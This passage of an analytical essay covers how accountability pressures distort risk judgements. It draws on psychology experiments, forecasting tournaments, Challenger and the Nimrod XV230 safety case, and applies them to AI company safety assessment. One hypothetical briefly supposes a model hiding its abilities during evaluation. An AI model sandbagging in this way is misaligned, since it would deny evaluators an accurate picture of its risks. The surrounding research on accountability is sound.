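When accountable participants knew only Robert's study hours, they made bold predictions. Once they had also read about his tennis and cheerfulness, their predictions returned almost to 3.0, the default the researchers had supplied. The same thing happened in a second task, in which participants judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser.

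Accountable people made more extreme predictions than everyone else when the extra details supported the evidence about study hours, so they weren't just avoiding extreme answers because these are hard to defend. In their notes, they found meaning in the useless details. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial. They seem to have believed these interpretations. If so, they reached a safe-looking number without deciding to protect themselves, and they reported what they believed, even though their beliefs had become less accurate.

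Tetlock and Boettger had warned participants that the information might not be useful, which weakens the objection that participants were reasonable to use it because people don't usually supply facts for no reason. Tetlock and Boettger also point to earlier experiments in which irrelevant information led people into clear errors. Those experiments used marbles and urns, so researchers could calculate the right answer.

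### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

When a decision could kill people, the easiest choice to defend is often to leave things as they are. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked participants whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. They varied the drug's benefits and side effects, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable. People were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. Accountable participants who faced a new drug with moderate or high risks were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed.

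Suppose a drug would save 1,000 patients and kill 50. If an official approves it, the families of the 50 will know whom to blame, but if the official rejects it, hardly any families of the 1,000 who die will ever learn that a drug could have saved them. An official who mainly fears blame will therefore give the 50 deaths far more weight than the 1,000. If the drug is already on sale, the same official may find it easier to leave it on sale, because withdrawing it would anger the patients who depend on it.

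These accountable participants also thought about the problem in more complex ways. Complex thinking seemed like a good result in the experiments on political opinions, but here it came with delay and buck-passing. Thinking more carefully can show people how hard a decision is without making them more willing to make it.

Tetlock and Boettger are reluctant to call this caution irrational, because that judgement depends partly on ethics. Someone may sincerely believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. But that belief alone would not explain why people became more cautious when they felt accountable.

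Similarly, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug compared with failing to approve a useful one, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse.

A manager at an AI company who fears complaints about a delay may find it safer to release the model. Patients who lose from a rejected drug rarely know it, but the people who lose from a delayed AI model include investors and customers who know what they are waiting for. The drug experiment therefore doesn't show that AI companies are too cautious about releasing models. It is a better guide to what might happen after release, when withdrawing a popular model would create an obvious group of losers.

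### Defensible to whom?

Students in a laboratory have little to lose, and they rarely share professional standards with their audience. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied staff at several advertising agencies, who did share such standards. In a simulated meeting, they first judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw consumer research and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how informative the research was and how accountable staff expected to be for their predictions.

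Accountability had opposite effects on different departments. Research and account staff, whose supervisors tend to favour quantitative analysis, relied more on the research when they were accountable. Creative staff, whose colleagues tend to value empathy and personal judgement, relied on it less. Brown calls this "policy bolstering", in which people favour the way of deciding that their own department respects. A figure that helps an analyst justify a decision may therefore be of little use to a designer.

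More encouragingly, accountable staff relied on their own judgement when the research was uninformative, so they seem to have read it closely. In the experiment about Robert, accountable students instead gave useless details more weight. Perhaps professionals are better at recognising bad evidence in their own field, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

But accountability also made the advertising staff more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. In the experiment about Robert, it made people slightly less confident. So when someone has had to defend a risk assessment, its confident tone is weak evidence that it is right.

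Brown's results suggest that asking engineers, lawyers and policy staff at an AI company to justify their views on a new model could make them disagree more, because each group may have learned to respect different kinds of evidence. An engineer might insist on a test score and a lawyer on a precedent, even though neither is the best guide to the risk.

### How often do managers protect themselves?

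Most of these experiments don't show whether people knew they were favouring a weaker answer. In *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration and asked them directly about defensive decisions, in which someone passes over the best option for the organisation and picks one that protects them personally. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. About 80% admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of the ten were defensive.

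One manager described hiring an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, despite being fairly sure that an outsider would do the job better. Another kept a senior colleague they expected to harm the team, to avoid a conflict. Avoiding conflict was the motive in 35% of the examples, and giving in to superiors in 19%. The researchers also describe managers who hire consultants after making up their minds, so that the consultants can take the blame if the plan fails. An assessor could use a published figure in the same way.

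The survey's numbers are rough. Artinger and colleagues think they are too low, because people dislike admitting to defensive decisions and managers who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded the survey to their staff. But the question began by telling managers that such decisions are frequent, which may have encouraged them to report more. Self-protection might also have played only a small part in a decision with "a defensive component".

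Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated failures as something to learn from rather than looking for a culprit. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and the survey cannot show which came first. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, therefore ran an experiment in which 315 managers responded to scenarios. Defensive decisions became more common when people on a team did not feel safe admitting mistakes and their leader also did not seem authentic. An authentic leader made up for the lack of safety. In a first estimate, the researchers put the opportunities lost to defensive decisions at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue.

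These surveys come closer than the laboratory experiments to showing distortion as the first section defined it. The managers say they knew which option was better and chose another. Their accounts may be wrong, since it is flattering to have known the right answer, but at least some probably did know.

A defensive choice can also be reckless. One example in the 2018 study is an investor before the 2008 financial crisis who thinks an investment is overvalued but buys it because everyone else is buying it. Tetlock and Mellers mention similar herding among mutual fund managers, who assume that nobody can fire them all. An AI company that copies its competitors' safety tests would have the same protection, because its competitors would also have missed anything the tests failed to catch.

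### Why suspicion favours calculation

In the examples so far, the answer that was easy to defend has been a number, a delay, a familiar candidate or following the crowd. The historian Theodore Porter explains in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) why officials so often choose numbers. He argues that they turned to fixed rules of calculation largely because they faced distrust from outsiders, rather than to copy the methods of successful sciences.

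An official whose authority is secure can say "in my judgement, we should build the dam". If rivals suspect the official of favouring a friend's land, the official instead needs a procedure that would give the same answer whoever carried it out. Porter calls this mechanical objectivity, and describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. Under a 1936 law, the federal government was to take part in flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Railways and electricity companies that stood to lose business challenged the Corps's figures, and so did rival government agencies with their own methods. Over the following decades, these disputes pushed the agencies towards detailed, uniform rules for what to count as a benefit and how to value it.

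Porter compares the Corps with experts who were equally good at mathematics but more trusted. French state engineers, who belonged to a prestigious elite, also calculated costs and benefits but had more freedom to set the results aside. British actuaries in the 1850s could have given a parliamentary committee a formula for judging whether a life insurance company was sound, but they preferred to be trusted. They told the committee that no fixed formula could show this and that it took the judgement of an experienced actuary.

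These comparisons make it less likely that mathematical skill alone explains the difference, but they cover only a few historical cases, in countries and professions that differed in many other ways. Brown's creative staff also illustrate that numbers protect people only when their audience respects numbers.

*Accountability sinks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Ivan Vendrov making a similar but much blunter argument about technology companies. He says they often choose simple metrics out of "cowardice" and mistrust. An employee who tries to understand how a new feature affects users has to make a judgement, and can lose their job if it is wrong. If they pick whichever version scores better, nobody has really made a decision. This is one person's impression of the industry, but it fits Porter's account closely.

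Calculation still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose what to count. Suppose an AI company measures a chatbot's danger by the share of 500 harmful questions it answers. Anyone can repeat the test and get nearly the same percentage, but people chose the questions and decided that answering 4% of them was acceptable. Those two choices may matter more than anything in the calculation, and they are easy to overlook once the percentage is reported.

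### What numbers are good for

Rules for calculating figures can also make officials more honest. The Corps's opponents were often right to be suspicious, and officials find it harder to favour a friend when everyone can read the rule. Vague words protect an assessor even better than a borrowed figure does. If a report calls an accident "unlikely", one reader may take that to mean 2% and another 30%, and neither could show that the assessor was wrong.

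If the assessor writes 2%, a reviewer can ask how they got it and compare it with another team's 10%. Over time, others can also score the assessor's record. Someone who gives fifty events a 2% chance each should expect about one of them to happen. If ten happen, the assessor has been far too optimistic. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, but assessors could make predictions about smaller events, such as whether outsiders will find a way around a model's filters within a month. Tetlock and Mellers report the argument that even rough measures of accuracy are much better than none, although people can improve their scores by adding easy questions.

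The space shuttle *Challenger* shows how useful such a comparison can be. It broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at roughly 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

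Both groups had given numbers, so their estimates could be checked. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had flown 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

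The origin of the managers' figure is less clear. Feynman suggested that they might have wanted to reassure the government to keep NASA's funding, or might have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Only the first explanation would involve distortion. In a later memoir, Feynman describes asking three engineers and a manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight from being completed. The engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that it was impossible to quantify, and that NASA judged reliability from past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. He gave a number, equivalent to 1 in 100,000, only after Feynman pressed him for one.

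The managers' figure was comforting, but it was a poor example of a defensible number, because the record of earlier rocket flights was much easier to justify. That record was also much closer to the truth, so the managers' estimate would have improved if someone had forced them to start from it. A documented figure can make a report better or worse, depending on what the assessor would have written without it.

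### A small model of a risk report

A simple calculation makes this dependence clearer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not come from data about any company.

An assessor has to report the chance that outsiders will find a way around a chatbot's filters within a month of its release. After considering all the evidence, the assessor believes the chance is *p*. The company's record of earlier releases provides a documented benchmark, *d*. The assessor then chooses a figure to report, *r*. They dislike misstating their own belief, which carries a penalty of *a*(*r* − *p*)², and they dislike having to explain a departure from the benchmark, which carries a penalty of *b*(*r* − *d*)². The weight *a* is higher for someone who cares about honesty or expects others to score their accuracy, and *b* is higher for someone who fears having to defend an unfamiliar number.

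The assessor picks the *r* that makes the total cost as small as possible:

*a*(*r* − *p*)² + *b*(*r* − *d*)²

At the lowest point of this curve, a small change in *r* makes no difference to the cost, so the slope is zero:

2*a*(*r* − *p*) + 2*b*(*r* − *d*) = 0

Rearranging this gives the reported figure:

*r* = (*ap* + *bd*) / (*a* + *b*)

The report is therefore a weighted average of the belief and the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is 0.05, but the assessor believes the chance is 0.20 because the new chatbot has a feature that the earlier ones lacked. If the weight on the belief, *a*, is 1 and the weight on the benchmark, *b*, is 3, the report is (1 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.05) / 4 = 0.0875.

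Suppose also that the company requires another month of testing whenever the reported chance is above 0.10, a trigger that works a little like a capability threshold. The assessor's belief calls for the extra month, but the report does not. This is how the result changes with the weight on the benchmark, if everything else stays the same:

| Weight on the benchmark (*b*) | Reported chance | Extra month of testing? |
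|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.125 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.10 | No |
| 3 | 0.0875 | No |
| 9 | 0.065 | No |

The assessor in this example never tries to get below 0.10. They would make the same compromise if there were no trigger, and each extra bit of pressure moves the reported number by only a few percentage points. But with the trigger, a small change in that number can determine whether the company acts.

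The same pressure can produce too much caution. If the benchmark is 0.40 and nothing else changes, the assessor reports (0.20 + 1.20) / 4 = 0.35. The company would have done the extra testing anyway, but it may now do far more than the assessor thinks necessary. An assessor who believes the chance is only 0.05 would report 0.3125 and trigger the extra month of testing unnecessarily. We therefore can't predict whether assessors who want a defensible number will report too high or too low unless we also know which benchmarks are available to them.

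The company's past record is good evidence, but the assessor's belief *p* already takes it into account, so moving towards the benchmark counts the same evidence twice. The belief could still be wrong. If the true chance is 0.06, the distorted report of 0.0875 is closer to the truth than the honest 0.20. As with the shuttle managers, a benchmark can reduce the error from a bad judgement, but the assessor has still reported something they don't believe.

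Moving estimates towards the benchmark also hides disagreement. Suppose a second assessor believes the chance is 0.40, while the first still believes it is 0.20. With the benchmark at 0.05 and the same weights as before, the second reports 0.1375 and the first reports 0.0875, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. A director who reads both reports may think the experts broadly agree, when the reports are close mainly because both assessors moved towards a number that is easy to defend.

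Real assessors may behave differently from those in this model. The penalty for missing the benchmark may not rise smoothly, and someone under pressure to launch might report a figure below both the benchmark and their own belief, which cannot happen in the model. Some would also refuse to give a number, as the shuttle manager first did. Assessors in the model know what they believe, whereas the students who predicted Robert's grades seem to have talked themselves into a new belief.

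A director who knew *a*, *b* and *d* could work backwards from the reported 0.0875 to the assessor's belief of 0.20. The benchmark may be in a footnote, but the weights are only in the assessor's head. The director could learn more by asking what number the assessor would have written if nobody had published the benchmark, although the assessor would have to justify that answer too.

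## Is it better to judge the process or the result, and how solid is the research?

The director in that example could judge the assessor's work by asking how the assessor arrived at 8.75%, or by waiting a month to see whether outsiders got around the filters. Under process accountability, people expect others to judge how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they expect others to judge how the decision turned out or how accurate their forecast was.

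If outsiders get around the filters, the director still can't conclude that the assessor was careless, because an event with an 8.75% chance happens about one time in eleven. This is a good reason to judge the process. But an assessor can follow and document every recommended step and still be badly wrong, and a director who never checks results won't notice.

### The case for judging the process

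Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review favoured audiences who ask how people reached a judgement. Two studies from the 1990s show why.

Simonson and Staw (1992) looked for ways to reduce escalation of commitment. As in Staw's 1976 study, participants decided how much more to spend on an investment that was doing badly. Some expected to be judged on their decision strategy and others on their results. According to *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral dissertation on accountability, those who expected to be judged on strategy put less additional money into the investment. This makes sense if people were protecting themselves. When only results count, writing off the investment guarantees a bad evaluation, while spending more might still rescue it. People judged on their reasoning can instead stop and explain that the evidence changed.

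In Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), participants estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes. The researchers thought that outcome accountability motivates people to be accurate but doesn't help them do it. Sluga says process accountability made the estimates more accurate. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that process accountability did not improve overall accuracy, although it improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination in the other. People are well calibrated if about 70% of the statements they call 70% likely are true. They discriminate well if they give much higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. Someone who says "50%" before every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate, because every toss gets the same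 probability.

### Simple and complex tasks

De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, challenged the view that judging the process is always better than judging the result. Participants in their three studies learned to predict a quantity from several clues. In simple tasks, each clue added a fixed amount to the answer. In complex tasks, the importance of one clue depended on the others. For example, a chatbot's knowledge of chemistry might add little danger unless the chatbot can also help a novice work out why an experiment failed.

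Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in the simple tasks, but not in the complex ones. De Langhe and colleagues think this is because people solve the two kinds of task differently. In a simple task, they can work out how much each clue matters, and expecting to explain themselves makes them do this more carefully. In a complex task, they tend to compare each new case with similar ones they remember, and having to explain the comparison doesn't improve it.

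Dangerous AI abilities often matter in combination, so assessors may benefit less from explaining their reasoning than people in the simple tasks did. But assessors of a new kind of model have few earlier cases to remember, so they may have to reason about the clues one by one anyway.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most experiments on this question lasted a single session and used problems that the researchers could already solve. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, instead used a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could answer up to 137 questions and change their forecasts as often as they liked.

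Everyone first took a 90-minute course on good forecasting practice, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to be judged on accuracy, on process or on both equally. Half of the process score depended on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written reasoning without seeing the forecast itself.

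The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. These are the average scores when the researchers combined everyone's forecasts within each group:

| What the researchers judged | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
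|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The gap between the accuracy and process groups was statistically significant but small, at 0.23 standard deviations. It was even less clear for individual forecasters. Those in the process group had slightly worse Brier scores than those in the accuracy group, but the two groups did not differ significantly on another measure of error. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the accuracy group.

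Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the accuracy group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that judging people on outcomes left them freer to learn from experience. But the accuracy group also received a score each time a question was settled, while the process group learned what had happened but didn't get its accuracy scores until the end. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from better feedback, which an organisation could also give to people it judges on process.

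Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than a group that nobody held accountable, by 0.49 standard deviations (0.282 against 0.411). This comparison is weaker because the unaccountable group had no training and, according to Chang and colleagues, was not well matched. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since forecasters accountable for accuracy did about equally well with and without it.

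Process accountability did make people better at sharing what they knew. The process group was less accurate, but when other forecasters read its comments, they changed their own predictions 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for comments from the accuracy group. About 85% of all such changes made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement was similar for both groups' comments. An AI company that wants outsiders to learn from its risk reports therefore has a reason to reward good explanations, but it shouldn't assume that its most persuasive assessors are its most accurate.

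### Pooling the experiments

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) is a meta-analysis of nine experiments with 1,080 participants. It found no statistically significant difference in performance between process and outcome accountability. The estimate was −0.09 standard deviations, slightly in favour of judging outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.03.

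They then classed the experiments by task complexity. Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six with complex tasks, and process accountability did better by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person in the better group would outperform about 68% of the other group on the complex tasks and about 83% on the simple ones.

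This agrees with de Langhe and colleagues that process accountability helps most with simple tasks, but the numbers are not very reliable. Two raters scored each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects of complexity. The "complex" tasks scored only 2 or 3 out of 9 in total, and thinking up ideas for a new product scored 0. Forecasting world events for ten months got the same total as predicting how popular a phone would be. Even among tasks in the same category, simple or complex, results varied far more than chance would explain, so the averages may not describe any particular task well.

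The data may also contain mistakes. The table of studies lists group sizes of 207 and 215 for a small computer simulation, the same numbers it gives for the forecasting tournament. If the same error entered the calculations, the simulation got too much weight. Sharon and colleagues also left Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's study, one of the main ones in favour of judging the process, out of the meta-analysis because they couldn't obtain the necessary figures.

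### Ritual, luck and gaming

Tetlock and Mellers considered the same choice for intelligence agencies, whose analysts make uncertain forecasts about dangerous events. They worried that process rules can become a ritual in which analysts focus on convincing superiors that they have been rigorous, and friendly reviewers approve each other's work without finding its mistakes. Similarly, a safety team could complete every test in its company's safety framework without asking whether any of them would detect the danger.

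Judging outcomes would expose some of these failures. It could also protect an analyst with an unpopular view, because colleagues who dismiss the analyst's methods would find it harder to dismiss a good record. But it punishes people for bad luck and gives them a reason to manipulate the measure. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers changed the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them, which made reported earnings rise steadily but lost the company money. A forecaster can also manipulate the measure by describing a wrong prediction as almost right, or as right except for the date.

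Warnings are also hard to judge by results, because a good one may prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an assessor warns that outsiders will get around a chatbot's filters, and the company strengthens the filters. If nobody then gets around them, the warning looks mistaken. The company could score the warning fairly only if the assessor had also forecast what would happen with the stronger filters.

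Hybrid systems can limit some of this damage. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of banks that reward traders for profits but limit the risks they may take. A trader who makes a fortune by breaking the limits can still be fired. The tournament somewhat supports hybrids, since the hybrid forecasters were nearly as accurate as the outcome group and nearly as persuasive as the process group. But it included only one hybrid, which weighted process and outcome equally.

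### The evaluator who raises a false alarm

Even evaluators who mean to judge the process may find it hard to ignore the result. Auditors, who check companies' accounts, are supposed to investigate suspicious figures, even though many turn out to be correct. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart, 2016) found that evaluators marked down auditors who had been appropriately suspicious but had not found a misstatement. This is an example of the outcome effect, in which knowing how a decision turned out changes people's opinion of how well someone made it. A 2019 follow-up by Brazel, Gimbar, Maksymov and Schaefer found the effect again and failed to reduce it.

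A safety evaluator at an AI company could face the same treatment. Suppose the evaluator sees signs that a model is hiding its abilities and asks for three more weeks of tests, which find nothing. The request may have been right given what the evaluator knew, but colleagues will remember the delay. After a few such experiences, the evaluator may wait for stronger evidence before speaking up.

Waiting for stronger evidence doesn't make the evaluator any better at recognising danger. As Tetlock and Mellers explain, if accountability does not improve people's ability to tell real signals from noise, it can only change which mistakes they make. An invented example shows how costly this can be. Suppose an evaluator examines 1,000 warning signs over several years, of which 100 point to real problems and 900 are harmless. If the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in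 both groups, an equally skilled evaluator could get either of these results:

| | Speaks up early | Waits for stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems caught | 80 | 52 |
| Real problems missed | 20 | 48 |
| False alarms | 180 | 45 |

By waiting, the evaluator avoids 135 false alarms but misses 28 more real problems. Speaking up early is therefore better if missing a problem is at least five times as bad as raising a false alarm, which seems likely when the problem is a dangerous model. But 69% of the early evaluator's alarms are false, so a manager who judges each alarm by whether it found a real problem will be disappointed most of the time, even when the evaluator has chosen the better policy.

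If managers punish only missed problems, evaluators have an incentive to raise an alarm about almost everything, and managers may then stop listening. Companies therefore need to tell evaluators how many false alarms they will accept for each problem caught, and to judge evaluators on many alarms together rather than on the latest one.

### Do the findings hold up?

Simonson and Staw's study suggested that process accountability reduces escalation, but the result has not been replicated. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues copied the study's materials and procedure as closely as they could, but did not find the original effects. They tried again with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, and still did not find them. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records this replication as a failure and lists no other replication of the study.

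Sluga writes of an "almost complete lack of independent replication studies" on process and outcome accountability. He nonetheless thinks most published comparisons favour process accountability, but nobody has established why. One popular explanation is that people become stressed when only results count. Sluga knew of only one study that had measured stress, and it found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. Researchers also mean different things by outcome accountability. In some experiments people must explain their results to someone, while in others they earn more money for better answers.

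Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no accountability. Participants looked at pictures of imaginary bugs and learned to estimate how toxic each was from features such as leg length and spots. They made 250 practice judgements, with feedback after each. At 20 random points, some participants had to explain their judgement well enough for another person to reproduce it. In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features' effects on toxicity multiplied, and the researchers expected explaining to make judgements worse. They expected it to help in the second experiment, with 110 people, where the effects added up.

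Explaining a judgement did neither, and only made people slightly less confident in it. The first experiment's data on how participants later judged new bugs were about five and a half times more likely if explaining made no difference than if it did. The second experiment's data were about eleven times more likely if explaining made no difference than if it helped.

One possible reason for the conflict with earlier studies is that they mostly compared process accountability with outcome accountability. If judging people on results makes their judgement worse, process accountability will look good by comparison even if it has no effect. The forecasting tournament is evidence against this explanation, because its outcome-accountable forecasters did better than people who were accountable for nothing. Hoffmann and colleagues also paid everyone for accuracy, so even the comparison group had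 a mild form of outcome accountability. The 20 written explanations may also have put too little pressure on participants.

The 2025 replication partly supported Staw's 1976 result, and its researchers preregistered it, meaning they committed to their methods and analysis before seeing the data. But they tested the effect of responsibility for a bad investment, so the study does not settle whether judging the process would help.

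### From students to safety teams

Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) searched for experiments on accountability of any kind and found 266, in 211 studies published up to 2016. About 83% took place in a laboratory and 73% mostly used students. The most frequent finding was that accountable people take longer to decide. The extra time may improve the decision, but people can also use it to prepare a better defence.

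Schillemans later tested whether the findings apply to professionals. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) describes an experiment, inspired by Tetlock's murder-trial study, in which 248 people, including students and staff who do regulatory work, judged a case with incomplete and conflicting information. Accountable regulators took longer, remembered the facts better and did not give too much weight to whatever they had read last. The professionals were more accurate than the students, so studies of students may overstate the mistakes that experienced assessors make.

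This is some of the best evidence that accountability can help people whose job is to judge risks. But the case was artificial, and the experiment did not compare judging the process with judging the result. Most of the improvements were in signs of careful work, which don't guarantee a correct answer.

Process accountability in the laboratory may also differ from process accountability at a company. In most experiments, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock explain in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014), people don't know what their evaluator considers a good process. They have to prepare for any reasonable objection, as did participants in earlier studies who didn't know their audience's views. Company staff usually do know the approved procedure, and it is safest for them to follow it even when it is flawed. Asking an assessor "Did you run the required tests?" and asking "Why do you think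 these tests would have found the danger?" are both forms of process accountability, but only the second resembles what most experiments studied.

Patil and colleagues also suspect that the process groups received friendlier treatment. Researchers often invited them to an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel that their views mattered. The outcome groups sometimes just received a bonus for right answers. If this explains part of the process groups' advantage, an AI company that demands explanations because it distrusts its staff may not get the same benefit.

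Forecasters in the tournament also had no personal stake in whether North Korea tested a missile. Staff assessing a new model may have worked on it for a year and own shares that could rise when it comes out. Outcome accountability should in principle discourage them from being too optimistic, but it worked in the tournament because events soon settled dozens of questions. An AI company can't check its estimates of the risk of catastrophe this way.

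Suppose each of a company's next 20 models has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. One assessor correctly reports 1% every time, and another reports 0%. The chance that no catastrophe happens is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. If none happens, the assessor who reported 0% gets a perfect Brier score, and the accurate one does very slightly worse. Only a catastrophe would reveal the mistake. Even an assessor with a good record on smaller, more frequent events may be wrong about catastrophes.

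For the largest risks, then, reviewers have little choice but to judge the reasoning, even though the evidence for doing so is mixed. They also need to be able to recognise good reasoning. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, people who gave fuller explanations were no more accurate about the bugs. Experts can presumably learn more from a detailed safety argument than from a few lines about leg length, but they would have to look for errors in it rather than give credit for its detail.

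## Did safety cases in older industries become defence documents?

Engineers in older industries have decades of experience in writing safety arguments for other people to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 had already led Parliament to start licensing nuclear sites. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted operators to work out the dangers of their own platforms instead of relying on inspectors with a list of rules, and safety cases became compulsory offshore in 1992. A similar requirement for military aircraft followed in September 2002.

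Safety cases were written partly for defensive reasons from the start. Ministry of Defence guidance mentions that a written record helps when experienced staff leave, and that courts give written justifications more weight than spoken testimony. A document that would help the ministry in court can still be a good guide to risk, but it could also become a defence document, which protects a decision without testing it.

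### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of the Royal Air Force (RAF), took on about ten tonnes of fuel from a tanker during a mission over Afghanistan. About 90 seconds later, the crew received fire and smoke warnings. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230* explains that fuel had escaped, probably passed through a gap in the insulation, and caught fire on part of the hot-air system.

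The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. In its summary, Haddon-Cave traces the danger to three design decisions. The manufacturers fitted a hot-air pipe in about 1969, connected a cooling system to it in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Together, these changes meant fuel could overflow near a pipe as hot as 400 degrees, in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system.

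BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that made these decisions, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

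Those involved in the Nimrod safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Their task, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, was to collect old design documents showing that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps in its safety. Haddon-Cave (2017) writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

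Thirty years without a fatal fire is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A fleet that averages one fatal fire every 30 years still has about a 37% chance of going any particular 30 years without one. The early years also gave the assessors little evidence about refuelling in flight, because the manufacturers did not fit the permanent equipment until about 1989 and the RAF used its Nimrods much more heavily from the late 1990s.

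When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air pipe. BAE's managers gave the impression that they had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them.

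The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". Its leader later told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had rated an explosion in that bay "improbable", according to a BBC report copied into *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion*, a pilots' forum thread. Most hazard classification schemes let assessors call even a catastrophic hazard tolerable if they think it is unlikely enough, so one poor guess about likelihood can determine the classification.

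The team had one more chance to notice the mistake when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but nobody considered what the burst meant for the safety case, which the team finished four months later.

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss of XV230. The review criticised ten people by name. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly. The press report *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* quotes Haddon-Cave's complaint that BAE had been "a company in denial" throughout the inquiry.

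The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says Haddon-Cave saw the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. This is a little misleading, because the dangerous design was decades older than the safety case. Haddon-Cave called the safety case the best opportunity to discover it. The safety case did harm by reassuring people who might otherwise have kept looking for dangers.

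### Self-defence or neglect?

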